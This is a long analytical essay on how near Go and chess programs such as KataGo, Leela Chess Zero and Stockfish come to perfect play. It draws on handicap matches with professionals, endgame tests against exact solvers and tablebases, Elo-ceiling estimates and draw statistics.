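Long before AlphaGo, professionals speculated about how many stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. In two second-hand accounts, the answer was three. Hyperpape recalled a top professional giving that number, and another poster thought the player was Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese professional of the 1970s. A poster in *How much stronger can AI be?* remembered that Shin had given the same number and said that he would bet everything he had on a four-stone game against God, though another poster doubted that he would still say so.

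These estimates were guesses, since nobody had played against a near-perfect player. Programs can now test them, but only by showing that an estimate is too low. If KataGo can beat a professional who has three stones, a perfect player can too, because it could choose the same moves. The practice results therefore suggest that three stones are too few for many professionals. They do not refute the estimate for Shin, who was unbeaten with three.

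The "best possible opponent" here means one that maximises its chance of beating the particular human it is playing, not one that only avoids losing points. Professionals who spoke of God presumably meant this more dangerous opponent.

The match cannot test the estimate in the other direction, because Shin's results depend on KataGo's errors as well as his own:

final lead = initial lead − points lost by Shin + points lost by KataGo

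The 7 points in the third game are the difference between the points Shin and KataGo each lost through mistakes, and different pairs of losses could have produced the same final score. If KataGo made no mistakes, Shin lost 7 points. If KataGo lost 5, Shin lost 12, and the same play against a perfect opponent would have reduced his winning margin from 11.5 points to 6.5. If KataGo lost 15, Shin lost 22, and with the same play he would have lost to a perfect opponent despite his two stones.

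The initial lead of 18.5 points is an estimate by programs, not a proven value. If they misjudge the opening in the same way, the calculation will be wrong too. It could also be wrong because a perfect opponent would lead the game into different positions, where Shin might lose more points than he did against KataGo.

So a handicap against KataGo shows roughly how many stones the program can give, which sets a minimum but no maximum for what a perfect player could give. Perfect play could be half a stone stronger than KataGo, in which case the old estimate of three stones would be about right for Shin, or it could be several stones stronger. Settling this would require knowing how many points KataGo loses against perfect play, which can't be learned from its games against humans.

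### Professionals have improved too

The human players against whom programs are measured have changed since 2016. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. They found that human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often tried moves that nobody had played in earlier games, and these new moves became better on average.

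Because programs grade the moves, it is hard to say how large the improvement is. A professional who copies a program's opening gets a higher score from a similar program, even if the old opening was just as good against other humans. This effect should be greatest in the opening, where players can memorise sequences. That agrees with Shin Jin-seo's view that human opening play has clearly advanced since AI arrived, while middle-game fights still depend on creativity and judgement.

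Shin's second game against KataGo shows that memorised knowledge can help against the program too. Park told The Korea Times that if professionals hadn't kept learning for ten years, even three stones would have been difficult. In his view, human players have gained at least a stone or so, but this is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement. Part of Shin's strength may also come from talent that no earlier generation happened to produce.

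Human players have also improved, which affects how well the match measures progress in programs. KataGo might have been able to give the best player of 2016 a handicap of three stones or more. The two-stone result in 2026 is therefore compatible with programs having become much stronger over the decade, but also with their having gained little in handicap stones while adding hundreds of Elo points against one another.

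Repeated matches would help separate these possibilities. Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year against the top-ranked player. He expects next year's might keep the two stones but let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns and use its full handicap mode. If Shin won again, the organisers could reduce the handicap, perhaps to an even game without komi. Changing the settings and the handicap one at a time would give much clearer evidence than three games under a single set of conditions. Keeping one setting fixed every year would also show whether the gap is growing.

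### Knight odds in chess

Chess players give handicaps by starting without one of their pieces. These handicaps increase in larger steps than in Go, because a knight or bishop, the least valuable piece after the pawn, is worth about three pawns. A player who starts without a knight would almost certainly lose against perfect play and, like a Go player giving handicap stones, has to provoke mistakes to win.

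For years, ordinary chess engines were poor at playing with a material handicap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, one of the strongest engines of the time, 5–1 in a rapid match in which Komodo started each game without a knight. Komodo was far stronger than any human in even games. But a grandmaster with an extra piece can trade off the others and win the simplified position, and Komodo's search did not account for how much easier this is for a human than winning a complicated position.

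The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, later trained networks for games at material odds, in which Leela starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. These versions keep pieces on the board and choose moves whose refutations are hard to find. Leela now often beats grandmasters in blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, even when it starts without a knight. Other versions start without a rook or even the queen against weaker players.

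Time matters as well as training. A trap that depends on the opponent missing one precise reply works much better when he has three seconds than when he has ten minutes, so the blitz results do not show that Leela could give a knight to the same grandmasters in a slow game. The contrast with Smerdon's match also doesn't isolate the benefit of special training, because he had more time and faced a different program.

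Chess shows that the handicap a program can give depends on whether its developers trained it to win from lost positions. KataGo learned mostly from games between equally strong copies of itself, and handicap games were a fairly small part of its training. A Go program that trained extensively against models of human professionals could learn which complications they handle badly. It might then beat Shin after giving him three stones, without doing any better against KataGo in an even game. In that case, its larger lead over humans would not mean it was closer to perfect play.

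## Where perfect play is known, how close do the programs come?

Shin Jin-seo's match did not show how many points KataGo itself loses to mistakes. Nobody can count them over a whole game of Go, but a computer can work out the exact value of some late positions in chess and Go. Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has used such positions to test strong programs one move at a time.

### What counts as a mistake

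Chess players have tables that give the value of every position with seven or fewer pieces, kings included. A tester picks a position from the table, has the program choose a move, and looks up whether the move keeps the value. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) count a move as a mistake only if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. If one move forces mate in 12, another forces mate in 40 and a third only draws, the first two are correct.

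This is a lenient standard, because a program could keep a winning position at every move without ever making progress. Its opponent could then claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often this would happen.

Similarly, in Go, the slack moves AlphaGo played when it was ahead are mistakes if the aim is to get the best score, but not if the aim is to win.

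### Leela in chess endings

The Alberta group tested Leela Chess Zero on three endings with three pieces (54,031 positions) and six with four (20.6 million), using every position where a move could change the result. They compared a strong network from 2021 with an early one that had received only 60 updates. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the thesis behind the paper, added 830,716 positions from a difficult five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table gives the share of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

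| Searches per move | Early network, four pieces | Strong network, three pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0 | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without any search than the early one did with 1,600 searches. With search, its errors in four-piece endings fell by almost two-thirds each time the budget doubled, from 714 to 249 to 89, or one mistake in about 230,000 positions. In the five-piece ending, each doubling removed only 40 to 46% of the errors, and the network still made a mistake in one position in 3,600 at 1,600 searches. It erred more often there in drawn positions (0.105%) than in won ones (0.011%).

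The number of moves to mate poorly predicts which positions lead to errors. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 moves, counting both sides, yet Leela chose a winning first move with and without search. Without search, Leela's error rate was highest at distances from mate that few positions share, even when the mate was close. A search of 400 removed the errors close to mate, leaving only errors in longer wins and draws.

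Most of Leela's mistakes began with the policy favouring a wrong move, and search usually corrected them. In one position the policy ranked a drawing queen move slightly above the winning move. On a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win, the network valued the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, so search needed only a few simulations to switch to the winning move.

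Search takes much longer when the values are also wrong. In another position, White has a pawn one step from promotion and a king in check from a rook. Two king moves win and a third draws, but the network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning move.

In a few positions, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. The policy's bonus for a move shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on the average value of the positions that follow each move. If the network overrates many of the positions that follow a drawing move, more search at first makes the choice worse. In one five-piece position, Leela picked a winning rook move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw. It did not return to a winning move until it had run 80,187 simulations.

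### Leela and Stockfish compared

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports similar tests of Leela and of Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search with a much smaller network. The tests used more than 18 million positions from 17 endings, including random samples of six five-piece endings in which Black has only a king and a pawn. Without search, Leela erred in 0.9% of the four-piece positions and Stockfish in 1.5%. With five pieces, Leela erred in 1.7% and Stockfish in 1.6%.

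Sadmine and colleagues then let both programs search up to 400 positions in three of the endings, chosen because the programs had differed most there. Both improved greatly, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin. This is hardly a fair test of Stockfish's full strength, because its designers made its network small so that it could search far more than 400 positions. Without search, the network can miss simple things. With a queen and rook against a pawn, it erred in only 0.4% of positions where White was attacking the pawn, but that was about five times its error rate where the pawn was safe.

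In Haque's table, the error rate without search rose eightfold from four pieces to five, but she had chosen a single five-piece ending for its difficulty. In the broader comparison, Leela's rate only doubled. Neither factor can simply be extended to the 32 pieces of a full game. An eightfold increase per piece would push the error rate above 100% by the seventh piece.

### Go endings in which the order of moves decides

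Nobody can build tables for Go like those for chess, because a Go board does not empty as the game goes on. Near the end, however, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. A solver can search each area separately and combine the results. If five areas have ten possible positions each, it examines 50 local positions instead of up to 100,000 combinations across the whole board.

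Combining the areas is the hard part, because several moves can look equally valuable when only one wins. Suppose it is Black's turn and White has three corridors, dead-end rows of 4, 3 and 2 empty points, each open to Black at one end. If White closes a corridor of n points, she fills one and keeps n − 1. If Black enters first and White then closes it, she keeps n − 2. Moving first therefore makes a one-point difference in every corridor.

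| Corridor Black enters first | Best play afterwards | White's points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | White closes a corridor of 3 and keeps 2. Black enters the other 3. White closes a 2 and keeps 1. Black enters the last corridor. | 3 |
| 3 points | White closes the 4 and keeps 3. Black enters a 2. White closes the other 2 and keeps 1. | 4 |
| 2 points | White closes the 4 and keeps 3. Black enters the 3. White closes what is left and keeps 1. | 4 |

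Black has to enter the longest corridor first, because that leaves him more to gain there later, while entering the shortest leaves nothing. If White needs four points to win, Black's first move decides the result.

In the Life in 19x19 thread where Spight drew corridors of this kind, iopq complained that programs cannot handle such endings, in which 20 moves may all seem to be worth about a point but only a few orders are correct. Twenty moves can be played in 20! (about 2.4×10^18) orders. Many of these lead to the same position, but that still leaves hundreds of millions of different positions.

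### KataGo against an exact solver

In their 1994 book *Mathematical Go*, Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe composed 22 problems of this type. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. Berlekamp reportedly beat a Japanese champion from one such position, then swapped colours and beat him again.

Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, tested KataGo on the problems, and Husna and Müller (2025) published a shorter account in *Analysing KataGo*. They also tested a second version of each problem, with stones rearranged so that the solver could prove which areas were independent. The solver then played out nine of these problems perfectly, which gave 126 further positions. Another 371 came from simplified versions of the largest problem, which has 29 separate areas. The table shows error rates averaged over five runs.

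| Positions | Number | Small network, 100 searches | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| Rearranged problems | 22 | 59% | 38% | 23% |
| Games played out by the solver | 126 | 16% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Simplified largest problem | 371 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With the same network and search budget, KataGo's error rate ranges from 0.3% to 26%, so it reflects the choice of positions as much as the program. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, while the easier positions often have between four and ten. Husna and Müller found that KataGo made mistakes especially in long corridors with similar values, and that it often chose a simple capture when another move was worth slightly more.

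KataGo is also better at finding a winning move than at finding the move that improves its position most. The solver can often identify a move whose local gain is at least as great as any other's, and such a move is optimal whatever else is on the board. In 345 of the simplified positions with such a move, KataGo with 100 searches always chose a move that preserved the best possible result, but it chose one with the greatest local gain only 74% of the time. In a closer endgame, choosing a move with a smaller gain could lose the game.

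### Does more search remove the errors?

Husna doubled KataGo's search ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The small network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the original and rearranged problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. This decline is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the two hardest sets had only 22 problems each and results varied considerably between runs. But the strong network's errors did not fall steadily toward zero over this range.

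In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 searches. It switched between three losing moves and estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although White can force a win. In the problem with 29 areas, it found a winning move after 1,600 searches but switched to a losing one when it searched further. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were too close to tell them apart.

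Leela, though, eventually settled on a winning move in each of the difficult chess positions that Haque searched further. In one pawn ending, it did so once the search reached positions that the network valued above 0.99. In a long Go ending decided by half a point, the search may find no such clear sign of a win until nearly every area is settled.

In the tests, search eliminated errors in the three-piece chess endings and nearly eliminated them with four pieces. In the hardest Go problems, the error rate remained substantial with every amount of search tried.

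### Small Go boards

On small boards, programs can be tested from the first move. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learned 7×7 Go from random play in about 250,000 games. Its best networks opened with the same moves as the solutions professionals had proposed. Their estimate of the fair komi, nine points, also matches Li Zhe's analysis. Morandin and colleagues believed that the program played perfectly or almost perfectly with 250 searches per move.

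Neither side of this comparison is proven, so the program and the professionals could share a mistake. Their agreement is still some evidence that they are right, because the program learned without human games. Morandin and colleagues also estimated that their networks would have a 95% chance of winning if they received half a point more than the fair komi. A perfect player would win every such game. The 95% figure is uncertain, because the lowest steepness they report for their win-probability curve would give only 73%.

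Networks with three blocks were enough for 7×7, and larger networks played no better. Morandin and colleagues doubted that their approach would carry over to larger boards, because a program could learn almost perfect play on one this small. Their 9×9 program beat a professional, but nobody has solved the 9×9 board, so we don't know how many mistakes the program made.

### How errors add up over a game

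If a player has probability p of making a mistake on each move, independently of other moves, the probability of playing 100 moves without a mistake is (1 − p)^100.

| Test | Error rate per move | Chance of 100 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, four pieces, 1,600 searches | 0.0004% | 99.96% |
| Leela, five pieces, 1,600 searches | 0.028% | 97% |
| KataGo, solver's games, 100 searches | 1.7% | 18% |
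| Leela, five pieces, no search | 1.86% | 15% |

Husna measured this accumulation directly. KataGo took White, the winning side, in 120 positions from the solver's games and played each one to the end against the solver. It won 109 times (90.8%), while the solver won all 120 when it played White. Tested one move at a time, KataGo had chosen a correct move in 98.3% of the positions. A player with a 98.3% chance of being correct on each of six independent decisions would get all six right about 90% of the time. KataGo ran 100 searches per move in these matches according to the thesis, but 500 according to the later paper.

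Many positions in a real game leave more room for error. Suppose a Go player loses one point on one move in 50, or two points on average over 100 moves. If she starts with a theoretical lead of half a point against a perfect opponent, she must avoid every error, and she wins 13% of the time. With a lead of 4.5 points, she can make four errors and still win, which raises her winning rate to 95%.

An error also doesn't change who wins if the player making it is already losing. In one of Husna's games, KataGo was playing Black in a lost position and made a mistake that increased its losing margin from half a point to one and a half. Against an imperfect opponent, a player who gives up a winning position may also regain it a few moves later.

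### What the tests imply for the full game

The tests could exaggerate how often programs err in full games. Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be hard, and the chess tables contain many positions that sensible play would never reach. The poster iopq suggested that a program might play perfectly from the empty board even if it couldn't solve arbitrary positions, because its opening moves could force the game into lines it knew. Jones's best Hex networks played about evenly against a perfect player on a 9×9 board, which gives this idea some support.

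There are also reasons to expect more errors in the opening and middle game than in endings. A search in a chess ending can sometimes reach checkmate, but a search on the tenth move of a Go game stops far from the end and depends on the network's estimates, which no table or solver can check. A low error rate in endings is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate in openings.

Experts are not reliable judges of whether a program plays almost perfectly either. Before John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, a seed game also known as Oware, people assumed that the best programs were almost perfect. The solution showed that two of them, Marvin and Softwari, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, respectively. Both were older programs, so these percentages don't apply to AlphaZero's successors.

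For full games of Go, self-play results give a lower bound on the error rate. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that both colours win some of these games, which could not happen between perfect players. Suppose each colour wins half. One of them has a forced win from the start, so it must make at least one decisive mistake in every game it loses. That colour therefore averages at least half a decisive mistake per game, or at least one every 200 moves if it makes 100 moves per game. Training games use short searches and deliberate randomness, so a program playing at full strength should make fewer mistakes.

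The same calculation would work for long games without added randomness. If one colour won 95% of them, the minimum would fall to one decisive mistake in 20 games. The true rate could still be much higher, because two copies of a program can miss the same winning move, in which case neither mistake shows in the result.

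## Is chess already close to its limit?

The best chess programs draw with each other so often that some researchers think perfect play cannot be much stronger. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops statistical tests for cheating, used two methods to estimate the limit. He estimated that perfect chess would rate no higher than about 3,500 to 3,600 Elo, and acknowledged that many others thought this too low. The best programs of 2017 stood at about 3,226 on the scale he used, so his estimate left them less than 400 points to gain.

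### Extending a line to zero error

The first approach starts from human games. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan collected 48,416 games between players with nearly equal ratings, ranging from about 1,050 to 2,800. He used the engines Stockfish 7 and Komodo 10 to evaluate almost three million positions from these games. If the best move would leave a player 0.48 pawns ahead and she chooses one that leaves her 0.27 pawns behind, her error is 0.75 pawns. Regan averaged these errors at each rating level and fitted a straight line through the averages.

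If players rated 2,000 lost 0.12 pawns per move and players rated 2,600 lost 0.06 (invented figures), each hundredth of a pawn would correspond to 100 rating points, and a line through the two points would reach zero error at 3,200. Regan's real data fitted a line extremely well and also reached zero error at about 3,200. This was a problem because the two engines already had published ratings above that, at about 3,340 and 3,350.

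Players seem to make larger errors when one side is well ahead. After Regan scaled down the errors in such positions, the line reached zero error near a rating of 3,400. His full model, which also counts how often players choose the engine's favourite move, gave 3,475 to 3,575. Both lines fitted well, yet a reasonable change in how errors were counted moved the answer by 200 points. Regan presented this as a warning about data of this kind.

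A reader posting as clumma suggested that the line estimates the strength of the judging engine, not of perfect play. A player who always agreed with the engine would show no errors, even if they shared many mistakes. Regan replied that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the result, whereas one would expect them to raise it if clumma were right.

In his later course notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he concedes much of the point. The judging engines run in a limited mode that he rates at 3,100 to 3,200, and he no longer trusts estimates above 3,100 from these data without other evidence. For one recent set of games, extrapolating to zero error gives a rating of 3,193, while extrapolating to a 100% match with the engine's first choice gives more than 5,000. Because the data allow both answers, they can't establish the rating of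 perfect play, so the estimate depends on the second route.

### How many draws the estimate needs

Regan assumed that a top program, slightly randomised, would score at least 10 to 15% against any opponent. The randomness prevents an opponent from memorising one winning game and repeating it. Under the Elo formula, a 15% score corresponds to a rating gap of about 300 points, and a 10% score to about 380. Adding these gaps to the program's rating of 3,226 gives a ceiling of roughly 3,530 to 3,610.

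He also described the assumption as drawing two or three games in every twenty, but a draw counts half a point, so that is a score of only 5 to 7.5%. That score would put the ceiling between about 3,660 and 3,740. Scoring 10 to 15% through draws alone takes four to six draws in twenty games.

The table shows how far below a perfect opponent a player would be rated if it drew some of their games and lost the rest.

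| Draws in 100 games | Score | Elo below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 512 |
| 20 | 10% | 382 |
| 30 | 15% | 301 |
| 50 | 25% | 191 |
| 90 | 45% | 35 |
| 99 | 49.5% | 3 |

A player who draws nine games in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the tenth is rated only 35 Elo points lower. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts expect, the room left above today's programs therefore depends almost entirely on how often they could draw against the most dangerous possible opponent.

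By 2025 Regan had become more optimistic about the programs. In his course notes, he calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every other strategy, and he finds it plausible that the best programs meet this standard in slow games. If they do, perfect play could be at most about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which by his estimate puts the ceiling no higher than the 3800s. He treats 3,500 to 4,000 as the reasonable range.

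Nobody has tested either assumption, because nobody has a perfect player to test it against. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that a perfect player could choose the sound moves most likely to lead a particular program into a mistake. Regan answered that "any strategy" already includes opponents who set traps. That is correct, but it also means that games between ordinary engines only weakly support the assumption.

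Regan did name a result that would refute the 2017 version of his estimate, which is a program scoring over 90% against a randomised Stockfish 8 on about four processors. Later versions of Stockfish have come close to this in very fast chess. *Useful data*, a copy of a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, reports a tournament between versions with five seconds per player per game, plus a twentieth of a second per move. Stockfish 15 finished 468 to 564 points above Stockfish 8, depending on the choice of openings, which implies a score of 94 to 96%. Regan's estimate refers to much slower games, in which Stockfish 8 would presumably draw more often, so this result casts doubt on the 2017 estimate but doesn't quite refute it.

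### Draws with days to think

According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from the starting position or any balanced opening, especially with long thinking times and powerful hardware.

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may consult engines. The 33rd world championship final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and only ten wins, all resulting from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players now share the title.

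If the games were independent, 126 draws without a win over the board would mean that probably fewer than 3% of games between such players end in a win. But the finalists can consult the same engines, so two opponents may overlook the same winning move. The draws therefore show that neither player managed to punish the other's mistakes, but they don't rule out that mistakes were made.

Players have begun looking for ways to tell stronger players from weaker ones again. Readers commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) discuss a scoring system that splits some drawn games 3–1 in favour of the player with more material. The system would produce more winners only by changing the game, and the best moves under it could differ from those in ordinary chess.

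### Openings that favour one side

Engine tournaments solved the same problem by changing the openings. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the organisers choose the first moves and the programs play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. An opening that gives White a large advantage is still fair, because each program plays White once.

The two TCEC finals that Stockfish won in 2019 each had 81 draws in 100 games, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The 2026 final had 36, with 41 wins for Stockfish and 23 for its opponent, Reckless. Organisers now choose openings that are harder to hold, and the programs have almost no say in them, as My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes. The lower draw rate therefore doesn't mean that programs have become worse at defending.

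In such a match, the program with the better side wins most of the decisive games. A program typically wins a pair by winning with the better side and drawing with the other. Winning both games is rare. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Stockfish did so once in the 2025 final after its opponent Leela ran out of time in a drawn position.

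Matches played from both kinds of opening show most clearly how much the openings matter. The developers' wiki reports matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, with 35,840 pairs of games for each setting. Stockfish 17 always had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while Stockfish 14 had the same time, four times as much or eight times as much. The table gives Stockfish 17's lead in ordinary Elo and on a second scale that compares only the pairs each program won.

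| Stockfish 14's time | Elo, balanced | Elo, unbalanced | Pair scale, balanced | Pair scale, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |
| 4 times | 19 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| 8 times | 7 | 46 | 48 | 50 |

On the second scale, the difference between two programs is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their won pairs, with pairs won 2–0 counted twice. With equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 12,279 pairs by 1½–½ and 1,196 by 2–0. Stockfish 14 won 131 by 1½–½ and none by 2–0. The ratio is therefore 14,671 to 131, or about 112, which gives 205 points. The 22,234 tied pairs don't affect this figure, but they lower the ordinary Elo difference to 72.

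The value of extra thinking time depends on the openings in the same way. When Stockfish 14's time rises from four to eight times its opponent's, it gains 12 Elo points from balanced openings and 42 from unbalanced ones. On the pair scale, it gains about 50 from either. Longer thinking still improves the program's play, but from balanced openings most of the improvement doesn't raise its Elo because the games still end in draws. This could explain part of the flattening that Braun found at large search budgets.

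New versions keep improving too. According to the project's announcements, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over its predecessor, Stockfish 17 and 18 up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, up to 44. These are best cases, and they depend heavily on test conditions. In 20,000 games from unbalanced openings, the testing site Next Chess Move found a 2025 development version 106 Elo points ahead of a fixed older one, but 232 points ahead when counting pairs of games. Gains also appear in slower games. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, found a later development version 15 points ahead of Stockfish 19 at 30 minutes per game.

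The pairs also prove that the programs make mistakes. A position has only one correct result, so if the same opening leads to a win for White in one game and a draw in the other, a program made a mistake that changed the result in at least one of them. With equal time, at least 85% of the pairs from unbalanced openings and 38% of those from balanced openings contained such a mistake. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, these minimums fell to 51% and 8%. These were fast games, and the weaker program probably made most of the mistakes.

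Unbalanced openings therefore show that chess programs can still improve. They are much weaker evidence of how far ratings from ordinary openings can rise, because a program playing from the starting position can avoid many of these difficult positions. A future Stockfish could defend them far better and still gain only a few rating points from balanced openings.

### Ratings above 3,600

Several lists already rate programs higher than Regan's original ceiling. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 on its blitz list in May. Chess Engines Diary (2025) rated a slightly older version of Stockfish at 3,759. The highest ratings come from Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103 on its list for this variant.

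These numbers alone do not refute Regan, because each list has its own zero point and its own pool of opponents. In late 2025, CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4,081 on its Fischer Random list and at 3,797 on a smaller list for a version in which the two sides' pieces are shuffled separately. The program was the same on both lists, so it cannot explain the 284-point difference. In its July 2026 update, CCRL strongly advises readers to consult other lists as well.

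Regan used TCEC's ratings because he thought them closer to the human scale. In 2017, TCEC rated the leading programs at least 170 points lower than CCRL did. If that difference still held, his ceiling of 3,600 would correspond to nearly 3,800 on CCRL's scale, about where Stockfish 17.1 is now. Stockfish has improved since then, which is a reason to prefer his higher estimate from 2025. However, the difference between the scales may have changed, and nobody can check either scale against human ratings at this level. According to the Stockfish developers, a human would need at least a handful of wins and draws against their program to give it a human rating. Odds matches with grandmasters don't help, since they start from a different position.

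Other estimates of the ceiling are no better founded. In a 2017 forum thread, *Historic Milestone*, Laskos gave a range of 3,700 to 4,500 on CCRL's scale and leaned towards 3,800. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argued for about 4,000, reasoning that chess is a draw and a strong enough player can always hold it. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't determine how high the ceiling is, and Friedel offers no calculation. A reader called jbuczyna replied that he had estimated a limit of 3,800 around 2010 by extrapolating how draws become more frequent with higher ratings and longer games. He now thinks 3,700 may be more accurate.

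### Why Go ratings spread further

Regan noted that AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,500 points above the best humans, and that AlphaZero had a similar lead in shogi, or Japanese chess. In chess, AlphaZero's lead was less than 700 points. He attributed the smaller lead in chess to draws.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one player's advantage over another varies from game to game along a bell curve, with an average of one standard deviation. In Go with a half-point komi, the better player wins whenever that advantage is above zero, which happens in 84% of games and corresponds to a gap of 290 Elo points.

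Now suppose a chess player wins only when the difference exceeds two standard deviations in her favour, and everything in between is a draw. The better player wins 16% of the games, loses about one in 700 and draws 84%. Her score is 58%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 55 points. The difference in skill is the same in both games, but in chess it is usually too small to turn a draw into a win.

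The effect grows as players approach perfection, because fewer of their errors are large enough to lose a drawn game of chess. In Go, a one-point error can still decide the game if the komi leaves the winning side only half a point ahead. A difference of 1,000 Elo points between two Go programs may therefore represent no more skill than a much smaller difference in chess. We can't conclude from the ratings that Go programs have improved more than chess programs or have more room to improve.

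### Close to perfect or too close to measure?

Two programs that draw every game may both be near perfect play, or both may have weaknesses that neither can exploit. Finding out which is true requires an opponent with strengths the existing programs lack. More thinking time provides such an opponent to some extent. If programs regularly missed ways to beat a rival from the starting position, some of the correspondence finalists should have found them in almost three years. They did not, which is decent evidence that a draw is hard to avoid by ordinary means.

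Correspondence chess does not test programs against perfect play, because the players look for good moves with the help of existing engines. An opponent designed to exploit one program's habits might still find wins. Strong programs also make occasional mistakes in endings with only four or five pieces, where tables reveal every error. In his slides *2024 Evaluating Engines Endgame* (2024), Martin Müller asks whether one can estimate how close such programs are to perfect play, and answers "In general: no".

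On current evidence, the best chess programs are probably within a few hundred Elo points of the limit in slow games from balanced openings, and perhaps much closer. The evidence doesn't rule out that they still make many mistakes in sharper positions.

Either possibility makes a 100–0 prediction less likely to come true in chess. David Silver's prediction was about the AlphaZero algorithm in general, and Peter Doggers reported it to chess players in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*. A single draw rules out such a score, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins and 72 draws. Even Stockfish 15's very large lead over Stockfish 8 in five-second games implies around ten draws in every hundred. If Regan's 2025 ceiling is right, no program will ever beat Stockfish 17 by 100–0 in slow games, because even a 50% chance of that score requires a lead of about 860 rating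 points, and the ceiling is only 200 points above Stockfish 17.

The prediction of a 100–0 score would fail even with unbalanced openings. That score requires winning both games in all 50 pairs, and Stockfish 17 won both games in fewer than 4% of its pairs against Stockfish 14 with equal time, whichever openings they used.

A chess program can still dominate its predecessor even when the score is far from 100–0. With equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 99% of the game pairs that were not tied, although its lead in ordinary Elo was only 72 points.

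## Which positions does self-play leave unlearned?

David Silver's argument that self-play keeps removing a program's errors relies on a proof that assumes the program tries every move from every position repeatedly. In real training, some positions come up in millions of games and most never come up, so a program can handle the unseen ones only if its network generalises from positions it has seen. Researchers have tested how well networks generalise by comparing their errors on common and rare positions, and by training opponents to find positions that a program misjudges.

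### Why most positions are rare

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, ranked the positions in AlphaZero-style training games by how often each one occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency S of the n-th most common position roughly follows

S(n) ∝ 1/n^a

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the exponent a is about 0.8 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, the 1,000th most common position occurs a tenth as often as the 100th. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law, because word frequencies follow it too.

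The branching of the game tree is enough to leave some positions unlearned. Suppose every turn offers ten moves, both players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position.

| Turn | Positions | Ranks | Share of games in which each occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1–10 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 11–110 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 111–1,110 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,111–11,110 | 0.01% |

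If every turn offers ten equally likely moves, each turn has ten times as many positions as the one before, and each position occurs a tenth as often. With b moves per turn, there are b^t positions after t turns, and each occurs in 1/b^t of the games. The share of games that contain the n-th most common position therefore lies between 1/((b − 1)n + b) and b times that. Both bounds fall in proportion to 1/n when n is large, so the shares approximately follow a power law with exponent 1.

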